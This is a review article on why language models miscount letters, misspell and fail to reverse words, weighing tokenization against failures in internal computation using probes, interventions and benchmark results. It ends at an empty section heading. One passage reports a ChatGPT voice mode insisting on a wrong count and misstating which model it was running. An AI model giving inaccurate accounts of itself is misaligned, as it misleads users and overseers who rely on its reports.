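# Tokenization versus internal computation as explanations of character-level failures in language models

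## Tokens, letters and the tasks models get wrong

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. They write working programs and solve hard mathematics problems, yet many have failed at spelling questions that a child can answer. The best-known example is "How many r's are in strawberry?", to which several leading models replied "two". According to Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly*, the question spread across social media and technology forums around mid-2024, and people were still using it as a test in 2026. Counting letters, spelling a word out and reversing it are character-level tasks, meaning that their answers depend on the letters of a word.

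The usual explanation for character-level failures is tokenization. Software splits text into chunks called tokens, often a word or part of a word, and gives the language model an identity number for each token instead of its letters. A rival explanation is that the model recovers the letters anyway and makes the error later, when it has to count or reorder them. Some researchers think the cause varies by task. Choosing between these views requires knowing what happens to a word as the model processes it.

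### From text to tokens

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, describe tokens, which are frequent chunks of letters, as a compromise between whole words and single letters. A model that predicted whole words would have to estimate a probability for every form of every word in every language it covers. A model that predicted single letters would choose among very few options, but it would need far more predictions for the same text, and each prediction takes computation. GPT-3, for instance, splits the 20 characters of "The sun is brilliant" into four tokens.

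Most current models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 for data compression and Rico Sennrich and colleagues adapted to machine translation in 2016. BPE starts from single characters (in practice usually bytes). It counts every adjacent pair in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Suppose the training text consists of "raw" six times, "straw" three times, and "rat" and "stop" twice each. The pair "r" and "a" occurs 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 times, more often than any other, so BPE merges it first.

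| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | "straw" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | s · t · r · a · w |
| 1 | r + a | 11 | s · t · ra · w |
| 2 | ra + w | 9 | s · t · raw |
| 3 | s + t | 5 | st · raw |

If the procedure stops here, the vocabulary consists of seven single letters and three merged units. The letters get the numbers 1 to 7 in alphabetical order, "ra" gets 8, "raw" gets 9 and "st" gets 10. The model then receives "straw" as 10, 9, "rat" as 8, 6, and "r" on its own as 4. All three contain an r, but no number appears in more than one of them.

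Real vocabularies are much larger (GPT-4's has about 100,000 entries) and messier. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 written forms of "strawberry" and how GPT-4's tokenizer splits each. The plain lower-case word becomes "str", "aw" and "berry". An opening bracket in front turns the first chunk into "(str", and the word in capitals ends in "B" and "ERRY". The 16 forms use 22 different tokens in total. "Apple" has 11 entries, which differ in things like capitals and leading spaces. The splits also vary between models. GPT-4o divides "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", as Fu and colleagues note. Any description of how a model receives this word therefore has to include the model's name and the exact string, including any space before it.

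### From token numbers to an answer

The model's first operation is to look the numbers up in a table. For each token the table holds a vector, a list of numbers that training has adjusted, and this vector is the token embedding. In the largest models that Rabe and colleagues trained, at roughly 0.8 billion parameters and with GPT-4's vocabulary, an embedding has 1,536 numbers. If $t_i$ is the token number at position $i$ and $E$ is the table, the model begins with

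$$h_i^{(0)} = E[t_i]$$

and "strawberry" has become three such vectors. Each layer of the network then adds something to the vector at each position:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + \Delta_i^{(l)}$$

The added part $\Delta_i^{(l)}$ comes from an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which works on one position at a time. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to get a score for each vocabulary entry, and these scores determine the next token. Given the prompt "The number of times the letter R occurs in strawberry is", Rabe and colleagues' standard model continued with "2".

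The sequence s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y appears nowhere in this chain. The tokenizer's table assigns exactly one string to each token number, so a short program with access to the table would count the r's without error. The model has no access to the table, so it has to learn from its training text that the token "berry" goes with the letters b, e, r, r and y. It can learn this, for example, from passages where someone spells a word aloud, or from misspellings and hyphenations that split the same word into different tokens. It has to learn the spellings of "Berry", "ERRY" and other tokens separately.

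Rabe and colleagues argue that this makes learning inefficient, and they propose building the spelling into the embeddings. They also concede that any modern architecture can learn how its tokens are spelled if the training data are right. Nearly every current model reads tokens, including those that count correctly, so reading tokens cannot by itself explain an error. The explanation needs a further claim, for instance that the model never learned the token's spelling well enough, or learned it in a form it cannot use for the task.

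### The failures

Letter counting has attracted the most research. A typical question is how many times "s" appears in "mississippi" (four). *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) contains counting questions about strings of 4 to 10 characters, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 89% of them correctly. In a harder test, Fu and colleagues asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 to count every letter in each of 10,000 words, and marked a word wrong if any count was off. GPT-4o did best but still failed on 17% of the words, and most of the models failed on more than half. Errors were much more common when a letter occurred more than once in a word.

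A stranger case, from September 2026, appears in a video described in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026). A user asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". The system spells the word correctly, letter by letter, but insists that it contains three e's, when it contains four. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, not GPT-6 as the chatbot had claimed. One video gives no error rate, and it is unclear how a speech system represents letters it has just spoken. Still, it is hard to blame the error on ignorance of the spelling, since the system had just spelled the word correctly.

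Models find it harder to identify the letter at a given position, or the position of a given letter, than to count letters. Uzan and Pinter ask, for example, for the index of the last "n" in "cinnamon", which is 7 when counting from zero. GPT-4o correctly answered 65% of questions about the first occurrence of a letter and 63% of those about the last. Across the seven models they tested, all from 2023 and 2024, average accuracy was 77% for counting a letter, 44% for finding its first occurrence and 32% for finding its last.

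Models also make spelling mistakes. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, spelled "journalism" as "j-o-u-r-n-a-d-i-s-m", according to LiFO's *Γιατί η AI της Google δεν μπορεί να γράψει σωστά*, a Greek article relaying TechCrunch's reporting. Only one of the ten letters is wrong. The same system said that "Google" contains two p's, and Google acknowledged that its models still have trouble counting letters within words.

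Reversal means writing a word's letters backwards. It is unrelated to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Rabe and colleagues tested two of their 0.8-billion-parameter models on 100 words, and both scored zero. The models kept spelling the words forwards, writing "wheat" instead of "taehw". One of the two had spellings built into its embeddings, which had improved its counting but not its reversals. Both models are far smaller than the ones companies deploy, but the difference between counting and reversal is a first reason to doubt that one cause explains the failures on every task.

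### How current models do

Most of these scores belong to models that are at least two years old, so they are a poor guide to how often a system of late 2026 goes wrong. The strawberry question is also a poor guide, because models can answer it correctly and still fail on small variations. Rabe and colleagues found that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered it correctly when asked directly. On 16 November they gave ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini variations of the question and got wrong answers from each. The variations used misspelled words, a made-up word and, for Gemini, a "strawberry" with an extra r and a parenthesis. They write that such examples were not hard to find. They also published exchanges from 7 January 2026 that they take as evidence that developers had trained the strawberry question itself into recent models.

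On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official X account announced that the chatbot could finally count the r's in "strawberry". Users then tried "cranberry", which also has three, and one of them got the answer "one". A reporter repeated the test on GPT-5.5 for TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) and got three for "strawberry" but two for "cranberry". He suspected that the fix covered only specific cases.

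If a model has learned "three" as the reply to a famous question, its correct answer doesn't show whether it has access to letters. Its errors on near-copies of that question are also hard to interpret, because the memorized reply may interfere with what the model would otherwise compute. A useful test needs many ordinary words that haven't featured in online jokes.

Studies of that kind exist for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and their results depend heavily on the model tested. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), Ayan Datta and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on letter counting. The models scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to nearly everything, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. All three families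 date from 2024, as does GPT-4o, which scored 89% on CharBench, though the two tests differ and the scores are only roughly comparable. A model that nearly always answers "1" may fail for a different reason than one that errs on about one word in ten.

Newer open models do better on related tasks. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight of them, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In its counting task, models give the length of a string, not the number of times a letter occurs. With four worked examples in the prompt, the Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 70%, 88% and 96%, respectively. Several models were nearly perfect at identifying whether a string contains a given letter. The best score was only 6.75% for extracting the characters between two given positions in a document of several hundred words.

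Many models can now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought and vendors often call thinking or reasoning. One would expect this to help, since a model that first spells a word has the letters in front of it as separate tokens. The evidence is mixed:

- Larni and colleagues found almost no difference between the two modes for Gemma4-31B on four tasks where it already scored near the top. Qwen3.6-27B got worse at recognizing palindromes with thinking switched on, from 95% to 89% after four examples, though with no examples in the prompt thinking had helped slightly.
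- Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a row, such as a series of a's with commas between them. Over 77 models that they could run both ways, the median gain from reasoning was zero.

In Dai and Fan's tests, the median model kept an exact count of separate items up to about 50, and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 89. "Cranberry" has only three r's, so a model that miscounts them has probably not reached the limit of its ability to count. However, the tested items were not letters inside a word, and counting letters within tokens may rely on different mechanisms.

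There is less evidence on the newest closed models, and it consists of screenshots, a journalist's trials and a viral video. It shows that errors still happen in 2026, but not how often.

### Correlation, decoding and intervention

The simplest way to test whether tokenization explains a model's character-level errors is to check whether errors become more frequent as words split in certain ways. Fu and colleagues computed correlations for their 10,000 words. For GPT-4o, errors had a correlation of 0.19 with the number of tokens in the word, 0.44 with the number of letters, and 0.50 with the number of repeated letters (letters minus distinct letters). They concluded that tokenization is not the fundamental issue. The results are evidence against the idea that more tokens simply mean more errors. But long words have more letters, more repeated letters and more tokens, so it is hard to attribute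 the errors to any one of these. Comparing different words also can't show what the model would have done with the same word split differently.

Researchers use decoding to test whether information about a word's letters is present inside the network. Their main tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's last letter, from the model's internal vectors at a given place in the network. They train it on some words and test it on others. If it succeeds, the property is decodable at that place. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) ran probes on 16 open-weight models and could read off a word's first, last and most frequent letters in all of them, even when the surrounding sentence contained no question about spelling.

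Probes can mislead in two ways. First, a probe may succeed through a shortcut. In the first version of Acharya and colleagues' counting test, word length alone predicted the right count 44% of the time, against 31% for always guessing the most common answer, because only a fairly long word has room for the same letter three times. A probe that seemed to detect letter counts on that test might have been detecting word length. Second, even a perfect probe would show only that the information is in the vector, not that the model uses it. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call their own results correlational.

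The logit lens is a related method that needs no training. It takes a vector from the middle of the network and multiplies it by the model's own output matrix, skipping the remaining layers, to see which answer scores highest at that depth. If "3" scores highest at layer 20 but the model outputs "2", the later layers may have introduced the error. The lens alone does not identify what in those layers changed the answer.

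An intervention changes the suspected cause and leaves as much else as possible unchanged. Researchers can change the input by giving the model the same word in a non-canonical tokenization, a valid split that the tokenizer would not produce, such as one token per letter. They can also intervene inside the network, through activation patching or ablation. Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run into another. For example, researchers can copy the vector at some layer and position from a run on a word with three r's into a run on a word with one, then check whether the answer changes from "1" to "3". Ablation removes the contribution of one part of the network, such as by setting its output to zero, and records what changes.

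Dai and Fan's experiments on six open-weight models show that a model may not use information at a position where a probe can decode it. A linear probe recovered the running count of items from the vector at the last position of the prompt, at every depth they examined. But when they changed the value along the direction the probe used, the model's answer stayed the same in essentially every case. When they replaced the entire final-layer vector with one from a different prompt, the model produced the first token of that prompt's answer. The vector as a whole therefore carried the answer, but the model was not drawing it from the part where the probe had found the count. Shifting the same direction at the positions of the items themselves, halfway through the network, did change the answer in three of the six models.

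A causal claim such as "tokenization caused this error" needs evidence from an intervention. A correlation doesn't rule out other factors that varied with the tokens, and decoding doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. But interventions rarely change only one thing. Some experimenters force a split into letters by inserting extra characters between them, and Uzan and Pinter object that this adds noise, lengthens the input and makes it less like the training text. If accuracy doesn't improve, the letters may not have helped the model, or the unfamiliar input may have cancelled out their benefit.

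## The case that tokenization is the cause

The tokenization explanation is older than the strawberry question. Its best-known statement is *Let's build the GPT Tokenizer*, a video lecture that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published on 20 February 2024, some months before the question spread. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) later turned the lecture into text under the same title. Near the start, Karpathy lists problems that puzzle users of language models and attributes each to tokenization. They include the inability to spell words or reverse a string, weak arithmetic, and poorer performance in languages other than English.

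### Karpathy's evidence

Later in the lecture, Karpathy tested the idea on ".DefaultCellStyle", a long entry he found in GPT-4's vocabulary. It is a piece of programming code that GPT-4 reads as a single token. He suspected that this was too much text for one token and that the model would struggle to work with its individual characters. GPT-4 counted three l's in the string instead of four. It also failed to reverse the string after he stopped it from running code. He then asked it to write out every character separated by spaces and then reverse that list, and it got both steps right.

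Karpathy and Turgutlu conclude that writing the characters out as separate tokens made them visible to the model. That is plausible, and a model that read letters to begin with wouldn't have needed this step. But the step worked only because GPT-4 could already produce all 17 characters in the right order, so ignorance of the spelling can't be why it miscounted the l's. The demonstration also covers only one string, with no comparison string of similar length that the tokenizer splits into several pieces. At this point in *Let's build the GPT Tokenizer*, Karpathy calls tokenization a "working hypothesis".

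Karpathy gives a clearer case of a tokenizer causing a model to fail. When users asked earlier GPT models to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, the models evaded the request, made things up or produced insults. His explanation, which he says nobody has definitively confirmed, is that the name was frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer and so became a token, but was missing from the text used to train the model. Its embedding would then have kept its random initial values. The responses are roughly what one would expect from a model with no information about a token, and they are very different from answering "two" instead of "three" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry".

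Arithmetic is a closer parallel to spelling. People add numbers column by column, but GPT-2's tokenizer makes 127 one token and 677 two, and it divides four-digit numbers in several different ways. The model therefore has to learn which digits each token contains before it can line up the columns. Meta made Llama 2's tokenizer split every number into single digits, which Karpathy and Turgutlu say was meant to improve arithmetic. They don't say how much it helped, but the change shows that developers took this kind of problem seriously enough to alter the input.

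### One unknown token spoils the count

Zhang, Cao and You (2024) make the argument in more detail in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence, while counting items one by one takes more steps the more items there are. Chain of thought gets around this limit because the model can write down a running count and read it back. The limit should hardly matter for short words anyway, since a model with as many layers as GPT-4 ought to be able to count to ten internally. Yet GPT-4 miscounted letters in words of 3 to 10 characters even with chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues infer that much of the trouble comes from what the model has learned about each token.

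They call this knowledge token awareness. It covers properties such as the number of r's in a token, which the model has to infer from its training text. Let $n_c(t)$ be the number of times the letter $c$ occurs in token $t$. For a word that consists of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_k$, the correct count is

$$N_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} n_c(t_i)$$

If the model works with its own estimates $\hat{n}_c(t_i)$ and adds them up perfectly, its answer will be off by

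$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(\hat{n}_c(t_i) - n_c(t_i)\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know how many r's are in "str". Its count for "strawberry" goes wrong at the first token, and even perfect counting afterwards won't correct it. The total would be right only if a second mistake happened to cancel the first. Small gaps in knowledge can therefore cause many errors. If a model had the right count for 95% of tokens, and its gaps were independent, it would get about 86% of three-token words right ($0.95^3$) and about 77% of five-token words.

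The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the model doesn't know which letters its tokens contain. Zhang and colleagues say only that it may not. "Str" and "berry" are common in English text, so a large model has had many chances to learn their letters. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy changed sharply with the separators between letters, but the strings were randomly generated, so the result is weaker evidence about familiar tokens like "berry".

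### Three claims with one name

People who blame tokenization make at least three different claims, and evidence for one can count against another.

The strongest claim is that the letters are absent from the input, so the model cannot know them. FastML's *How many letters R are there in the word STRAWBERRY?* compares the task to counting the E's in "77". The question makes sense only after someone expands the number to "seventy seven", and FastML argues that language models can't make that expansion. SecWest's *The “Strawberry R Counting” Problem in LLMs* quotes the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial, who told TechCrunch that a model has an encoding for the meaning of "the" but "does not know about 'T', 'H', 'E'". Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* that language models lack the concept of a letter.

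But a model can learn which letters a word contains even if its input doesn't include them. Someone who hears the word "strawberry" receives no letters either, and can still count the r's by remembering how the word is spelled. GPT-4 had evidently learned the spelling of ".DefaultCellStyle" too. One of Conde and colleagues' own results also suggests that models learn this kind of information. They gave GPT-4o additional training on the number of r's in 7,790 words, then tested it on 7,790 others. Its error rate fell from 15.25% to 0.74% for r's and from 11.77% to 1.60% for m's, although the new training examples gave no counts of m's. If GPT-4o had no information about which tokens contain an m, practice with r's could hardly have supplied it. It is unclear why the error rate for a's stayed at almost 13%.

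A more moderate claim is that models can learn a token's letters from text, but do so late and unevenly. According to Fu and colleagues, Andrew Shin and Kunitake Kaneko (2024) make an argument of this kind, that models rarely work with single letters and so get little letter-level data in training. The token-awareness argument is similar, because Zhang and colleagues accept that a model can infer a token's letters from its training text. On this view, a model may learn the letters in "berry" better than those in a rare fragment.

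The model may also encode the letters of each token but have trouble combining them across tokens. It might encode that "st" contains no r, "raw" one and "berry" two, and still fail to arrive at three. This is close to a counting failure, and it is a tokenization problem only if the difficulty disappears when the whole word is one token. Karpathy suspected nearly the opposite problem with ".DefaultCellStyle", that a single token can hold too many letters, so "tokenization" can refer to either problem.

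The claims lead to different expectations for four kinds of evidence, including the performance of models trained on bytes, the units in which computers store text. In English, these models read one letter at a time. Karpathy and Turgutlu consider this the ideal solution, but attention takes a great deal of computation on such long inputs.

| Evidence | Letters absent | Letters learned patchily | Letters hard to combine |
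|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on tokens | No better than guessing from letter frequencies | Good on common tokens, poor on rare ones, improving during training | Good on single tokens, poor on totals for the whole word |
| Error patterns | Errors on almost every word without a memorized answer | Errors follow particular tokens, mostly rare ones | Few errors on one-token words, more as tokens are added |
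| Letter-by-letter input | Large gains on all words | Gains mainly on words with rare tokens | Little gain, or a loss, because there are more pieces |
| Models trained on bytes | A large and lasting advantage | An advantage that shrinks as token models see more text | Little advantage |

The absent-letters claim is the easiest to refute, because a probe only has to identify letters in tokens it wasn't trained on. Acharya and colleagues' probes could already identify first and last letters. The distinctive sign of patchy learning is an error that recurs across words containing the same token. According to Fu and colleagues, a model that doesn't know "berry" has two r's should go wrong on most words that contain that token.

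Letter-by-letter input is a good way to separate the combination claim from the other two, because spelling a word out gives the model more tokens to combine. A large improvement would therefore count against the combination claim, though a lack of improvement could simply reflect the unfamiliar split. Karpathy saw an extreme effect of an unfamiliar split when he gave an OpenAI model ".DefaultCellSty", the earlier string without its last two letters. The tokenizer split this into four tokens that had probably almost never appeared together in training, and the model stopped at once without producing any text.

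### How the explanation spread

The tokenization explanation already existed when the strawberry question became popular. Willison (2024) had recommended Karpathy's lecture the day it came out, in a post with the same title, *Let's build the GPT Tokenizer*, because it explained weaknesses such as the inability to reverse strings. Prompt Engineering Guide's *LLM Tokenization* reproduced Karpathy's list. Anthropic's *Tokens*, a tutorial on how the company measures usage, opens with the r's in "strawberry".

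Karpathy had a suspicion and a working hypothesis about one string. *Tokenization*, a set of personal study notes on his lectures, is less cautious and traces "every" complaint that a model can't spell, reverse strings or do arithmetic to how the text was broken into tokens. Writers often support this claim by showing the word split into its tokens. This shows what the model received, but doesn't test whether the split caused the error.

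The split is also often wrong, or belongs to a different model. Conde and colleagues write that GPT-4o divides "strawberry" into "str", "raw" and "berry", which together spell "strrawberry", with four r's. A tokenizer of this kind could not produce that split, because its tokens must join to form the original text. Fu and colleagues, whose team shares two members with Conde's, give a split for GPT-4o that begins with "st" and is correct when nothing precedes the word.

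GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". Spicker's explainer on the strawberry problem originally gave "straw" and "berry", and Spicker changed this to GPT-4's split in December 2025. The newer GPT-4o has a different tokenizer, though the differences are sometimes subtle. Course slides from San Diego State University show that both models cut "antidisestablishmentarianism" into six tokens, but GPT-4 has "establish" and "ment" where GPT-4o has "est" and "ablishment". The "str" in Zhang and colleagues' example also fits GPT-4, but they ran their counting experiments on GPT-4o mini, which has the same tokenizer as GPT-4o. Its first token for "strawberry" without a leading space is "st", which contains no r.

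When someone types "How many r's are in strawberry?", GPT-4o receives the word and the space before it as a single token, number 101830, rather than as any of these splits. Qwen3.6 also has a single token for the word with a space in front, according to Inference Engineering's *Tokenization*, although it needs three tokens for the word without the space. So if GPT-4o answers "two" to the question in this form, the cause can't be that it failed to add up r's from several tokens. It may not have learned the spelling of token 101830 well enough, or it may have made a mistake in using that spelling.

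### Whether the matter is explained

In December 2024, commenters on *The "Letter Equity Task Force"*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, argued over how much tokenization explains character-level errors. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, could by then count the r's in "strawberry". In the post, it was asked to count the e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. It went word by word and got 10 of the 71 words wrong, giving "becomes" three e's and "powers" none. It also left words out. It gave a total of 56, though its own figures added up to 55 and the right answer was 50. When asked again, it gave 50 and a short program that worked.

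A commenter named Yuval replied, "Tokenization is the root cause of this pathology," and said this was no puzzle to anyone who had listened to the usual explanation. The linguist Mark Liberman was not satisfied. He asked why ChatGPT, which now seemed to count letters correctly in single words, did so badly on the words of a sentence, and why it couldn't add up its own counts. He wrote that tokenization was presumably to blame for the missing words too, but he couldn't see how.

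Liberman's point about the addition is strong. Once the model has written down a number for each word, the letters no longer matter, and not knowing how a token is spelled can't turn 55 into 56. Yuval argued that a model gives the right count for a word only if its training data pushed it towards that count, which is a version of patchy learning. He also said that the model is only continuing a text, not counting at all, but that could also be true of a model that read letters.

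Another commenter on Language Log came close to testing the tokenization explanation, though without mentioning tokens. ChatGPT correctly answered "How many instances of the letter R are there in the word 'strawberry'?", typed with double quotation marks around the word, but answered "two" to "How many Rs are in strawberry?" For GPT-4o, the quotation mark replaces the space directly before the word, which changes the word from one token to three. That fits Karpathy's suspicion about tokens with too many letters. But the first question also states much more clearly what the user wants, and nobody in the discussion tried the same sentence with and without the quotation marks. Liberman took the difference in answers as a sign that any hard-coded fix was fragile.

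## The case that internal computation is the cause

Language models also miscount things that tokenization doesn't obscure. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues asked seven open-weight models how many items there were in lists of 3 to 15 (*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, 2026). The task doesn't involve the letters of any word, yet accuracy on lists of common English words ranged from 30% for OLMo 2-32B to 86% for Qwen 2.5-72B. Qwen 2.5-32B got all 20 lists of ten words right, but only one of the 20 lists of eleven. All seven models did better on random strings of letters and digits than on common words, although the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. The strings were easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

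A model that miscounts whole words could also miscount letters it has recovered from its tokens. The internal-computation explanation is based on this possibility, but its supporters disagree about what goes wrong. Transformers may be bad at counting, later layers may override a correct count, or the model may fall back on common answers.

### Counting with a fixed number of layers

Someone counting r's starts at zero and adds one at each r. If $x_i$ is the letter at position $i$ and $s_i$ is the running count, then

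$$s_i = s_{i-1} + [x_i = \text{r}]$$

where the bracket equals 1 for an r and 0 for any other letter. Each step needs the result of the one before. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one item at a time, can update its count after every item. A transformer processes all positions of its input in parallel, so the fixed-depth limit that Zhang and colleagues describe amounts to one update per layer. Qwen 2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, could make at most 64 updates before answering.

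That is far more than a ten-letter word requires, and the limit can't explain why Qwen failed at eleven items. The argument also depends on the network counting one item at a time. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work by David Chiang and Peter Cholak suggesting that a transformer with hand-set weights can count without going item by item. They reply that ordinary training doesn't produce such solutions in a form that works on new lengths. That limitation matters less for English words, since nearly all are short enough to resemble words in the training text.

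*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies a different limit, the size of the model's vectors. In its task, the model must report how often the last token of a sequence occurs in it. For "a a b b a c c d a" the answer is four. If each distinct token has its own slot in the vector, with a 1 in that slot and 0 everywhere else, attention can average these vectors over the sequence. This gives 4/9 in the slot for a, 2/9 each for b and c, and 1/9 for d. Multiplying by the length, nine, turns the average into a histogram, and an MLP reads off the slot for a. If $d$ is the size of the vector and $m$ the number of distinct tokens, one layer can do all this whenever $d > 2m$. The network needs some information about length, because writing a sequence twice doesn't change its average.

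With more distinct tokens, the vectors can no longer all be perpendicular, so each token adds a little to the slots of others. Yehudai and colleagues prove that when $m \ge 2d$, the histogram method is off by at least $0.25\sqrt{n}$ on some sequences of length $n$. Another method works for vectors of any size. The last token attends only to its matches, so in the example each of the four a's gets a weight of 1/4, and an MLP converts 1/4 into 4. But this MLP must grow in proportion to the sequence length.

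They also trained small two-layer transformers with different vector sizes. The number of distinct tokens at which accuracy fell below 80% rose roughly in line with vector size, as the theory suggests. The commercial model Gemini 1.5 made larger errors when sequences contained more distinct numbers, and sequence length alone didn't account for the increase.

These limits apply to long sequences with many distinct items, and the proofs mostly concern a single layer with limited numerical precision. English has 26 letters, so a histogram of them fits in a vector of 53 numbers. Even the 0.8-billion-parameter models that Rabe and colleagues trained used vectors of 1,536. The second method needs about four MLP neurons per item, or about 40 for a ten-letter word like "strawberry", so neither limit explains a wrong answer about that word.

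The theory also treats each counted item as a whole token, which letters usually aren't. The histogram method could still work if each token's vector contained that token's letter counts. GPT-4o splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", which have 0, 1 and 2 r's. The average is 1, and multiplying it by the number of tokens gives the correct total of 3. So the architecture allows a correct count if the model has learned each token's letter counts. That leaves this version with the weaker claim that training on ordinary text hasn't given the model a reliable counting procedure.

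### A correct count that later layers override

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta and colleagues argue that models often compute the correct count and then fail to output it, because components in the last layers push the answer towards something simpler. This is possible because each layer adds to the residual stream. If $w_k$ is the row of the output matrix for the answer $k$, and one leaves aside a final rescaling, the score for that answer is

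$$w_k \cdot h^{(0)} + \sum_l w_k \cdot \Delta^{(l)}$$

Each layer therefore raises or lowers the score of each answer. Suppose that "3" has 8 points and "1" has 5 before the last two layers. If those layers add 1 point to "3" and 6 to "1", the model answers "1", even though "3" was ahead for most of the computation.

The prompt's format may trigger the override, regardless of the items. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Sohan Venkatesh attributes some errors Llama models make when counting repeated tokens in a list to a late MLP that responds to the format and writes the same wrong answer however long the list is.

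A model could also fail to use a correct count even if no layer suppresses it. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* that models store the count in a direction nearly perpendicular to the output rows for the digits, so changing the count hardly affects any digit's score. His proposed repair retrains only nine rows of the output matrix, which would make little sense if the count were missing from the network.

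Both accounts need evidence that the model formed the count. A probe can recover a property that came with the word, even if the model never worked it out as an answer. Acharya and colleagues therefore compared the word's own tokens, in a sentence without a question, with the last position of a prompt containing a question. About 70% of the letter information in the word's tokens was already in their embeddings. By contrast, a linear probe couldn't recover word length from the word's tokens any better than a simple baseline, but could recover it at the end of a prompt containing a question about length. This suggests that models work out some character-level answers when asked. It is harder to establish whether they work out letter counts, because a probe can infer those counts from word length. Acharya and colleagues chose not to rely on Datta and colleagues' argument that keeping training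 and test words separate makes further control tasks unnecessary.

### Falling back on common answers

A language model learns which continuations are likely, and some numbers are much more common in text than others. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested whether this affects counting. They picked numbers up to 100 that were at least twice as frequent as a close neighbour. They then compared accuracy when the right answer was one of these numbers with accuracy when it was one or two higher or lower. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better on the frequent numbers. When GPT-4 counted characters, its accuracy correlated at 0.88 with the answer's frequency and 0.76 with the answer's size.

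Some of that advantage may not come from counting. A model that outputs "30" by default will be right whenever the answer is 30. The list experiment has the same problem. On common words, Qwen 2.5-32B was 77 percentage points more accurate on lists of 10, 12 or 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 or 15, and its most frequent wrong answers were 12, 14 and 8. Its success on lists of 12 may partly reflect a tendency to output 12. Still, a limit on how far the model can count would make accuracy fall steadily as lists grew, not alternate between even and odd lengths.

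Frequency in the training text doesn't explain every wrong number that models favour. The models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested favoured different wrong numbers, and 99% of Llama 3.1-70B's errors were too low. For OLMo 2-32B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.66 with how often numbers appeared in a sample of its training text, but the correlation disappeared for lists of eight or more items. Ait Hou and colleagues also found that the preferences of Qwen and OLMo models grew stronger during the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

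When the question is how many times a letter occurs in a word, the common answers are "1" and "2". The base Qwen and Gemma models that Datta and colleagues tested usually answered "1", and most of the chatbot versions alternated between the two. A model that tends to give these answers would do worst on words where a letter occurs more than once, which is where Fu and colleagues found the most errors.

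But a model that lacks information about a word's spelling should also tend to answer "1", because most letters that appear in an English word appear only once. A preference for "1" therefore supports the computation view only if separate evidence shows that the model had the letters. The studies of lists are helpful because their items were visible in the prompt.

### What each version predicts

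The four kinds of evidence that distinguish between the tokenization claims also bear on these claims, as does a fifth, intervention in the late layers. In the row on letter-by-letter input, the model has to answer without writing anything first.

| Evidence | No reliable counting procedure | Later layers override the count | Common answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Good on the letters of each token, poor on the total for the word | Good on the total, even when the answer is wrong | No clear prediction, since the model may never form a total |
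| Error patterns | More errors as there are more letters to count | Errors depend on the prompt's format or on particular answers | Wrong answers cluster on a few numbers |
| Letter-by-letter input | Little gain | Little gain, unless the new format stops the override | Little gain |
| Models trained on bytes | Similar errors | Similar errors | Similar errors |
| Changing the late layers | No correct count to restore | Restores many correct answers | Restores correct answers only if the model had formed a count |

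The rows on letter-by-letter input and bytes contrast most sharply with the claim that the letters are absent, which predicts large gains in both. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, forced models to read words one letter per token and declared the tokenization explanation refuted. These two rows do little to distinguish the versions of the computation view from each other, or from the claim that models have trouble combining letters across tokens. Probes and changes to the late layers are more useful for this.

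The versions can also be true together. The answer that the last layers promote over a correct count may be a common one, as Datta and colleagues suggest. Or a model may have a poor counting procedure and give a common answer whenever that procedure produces no clear result.

### "Straw" has one, "berry" has two

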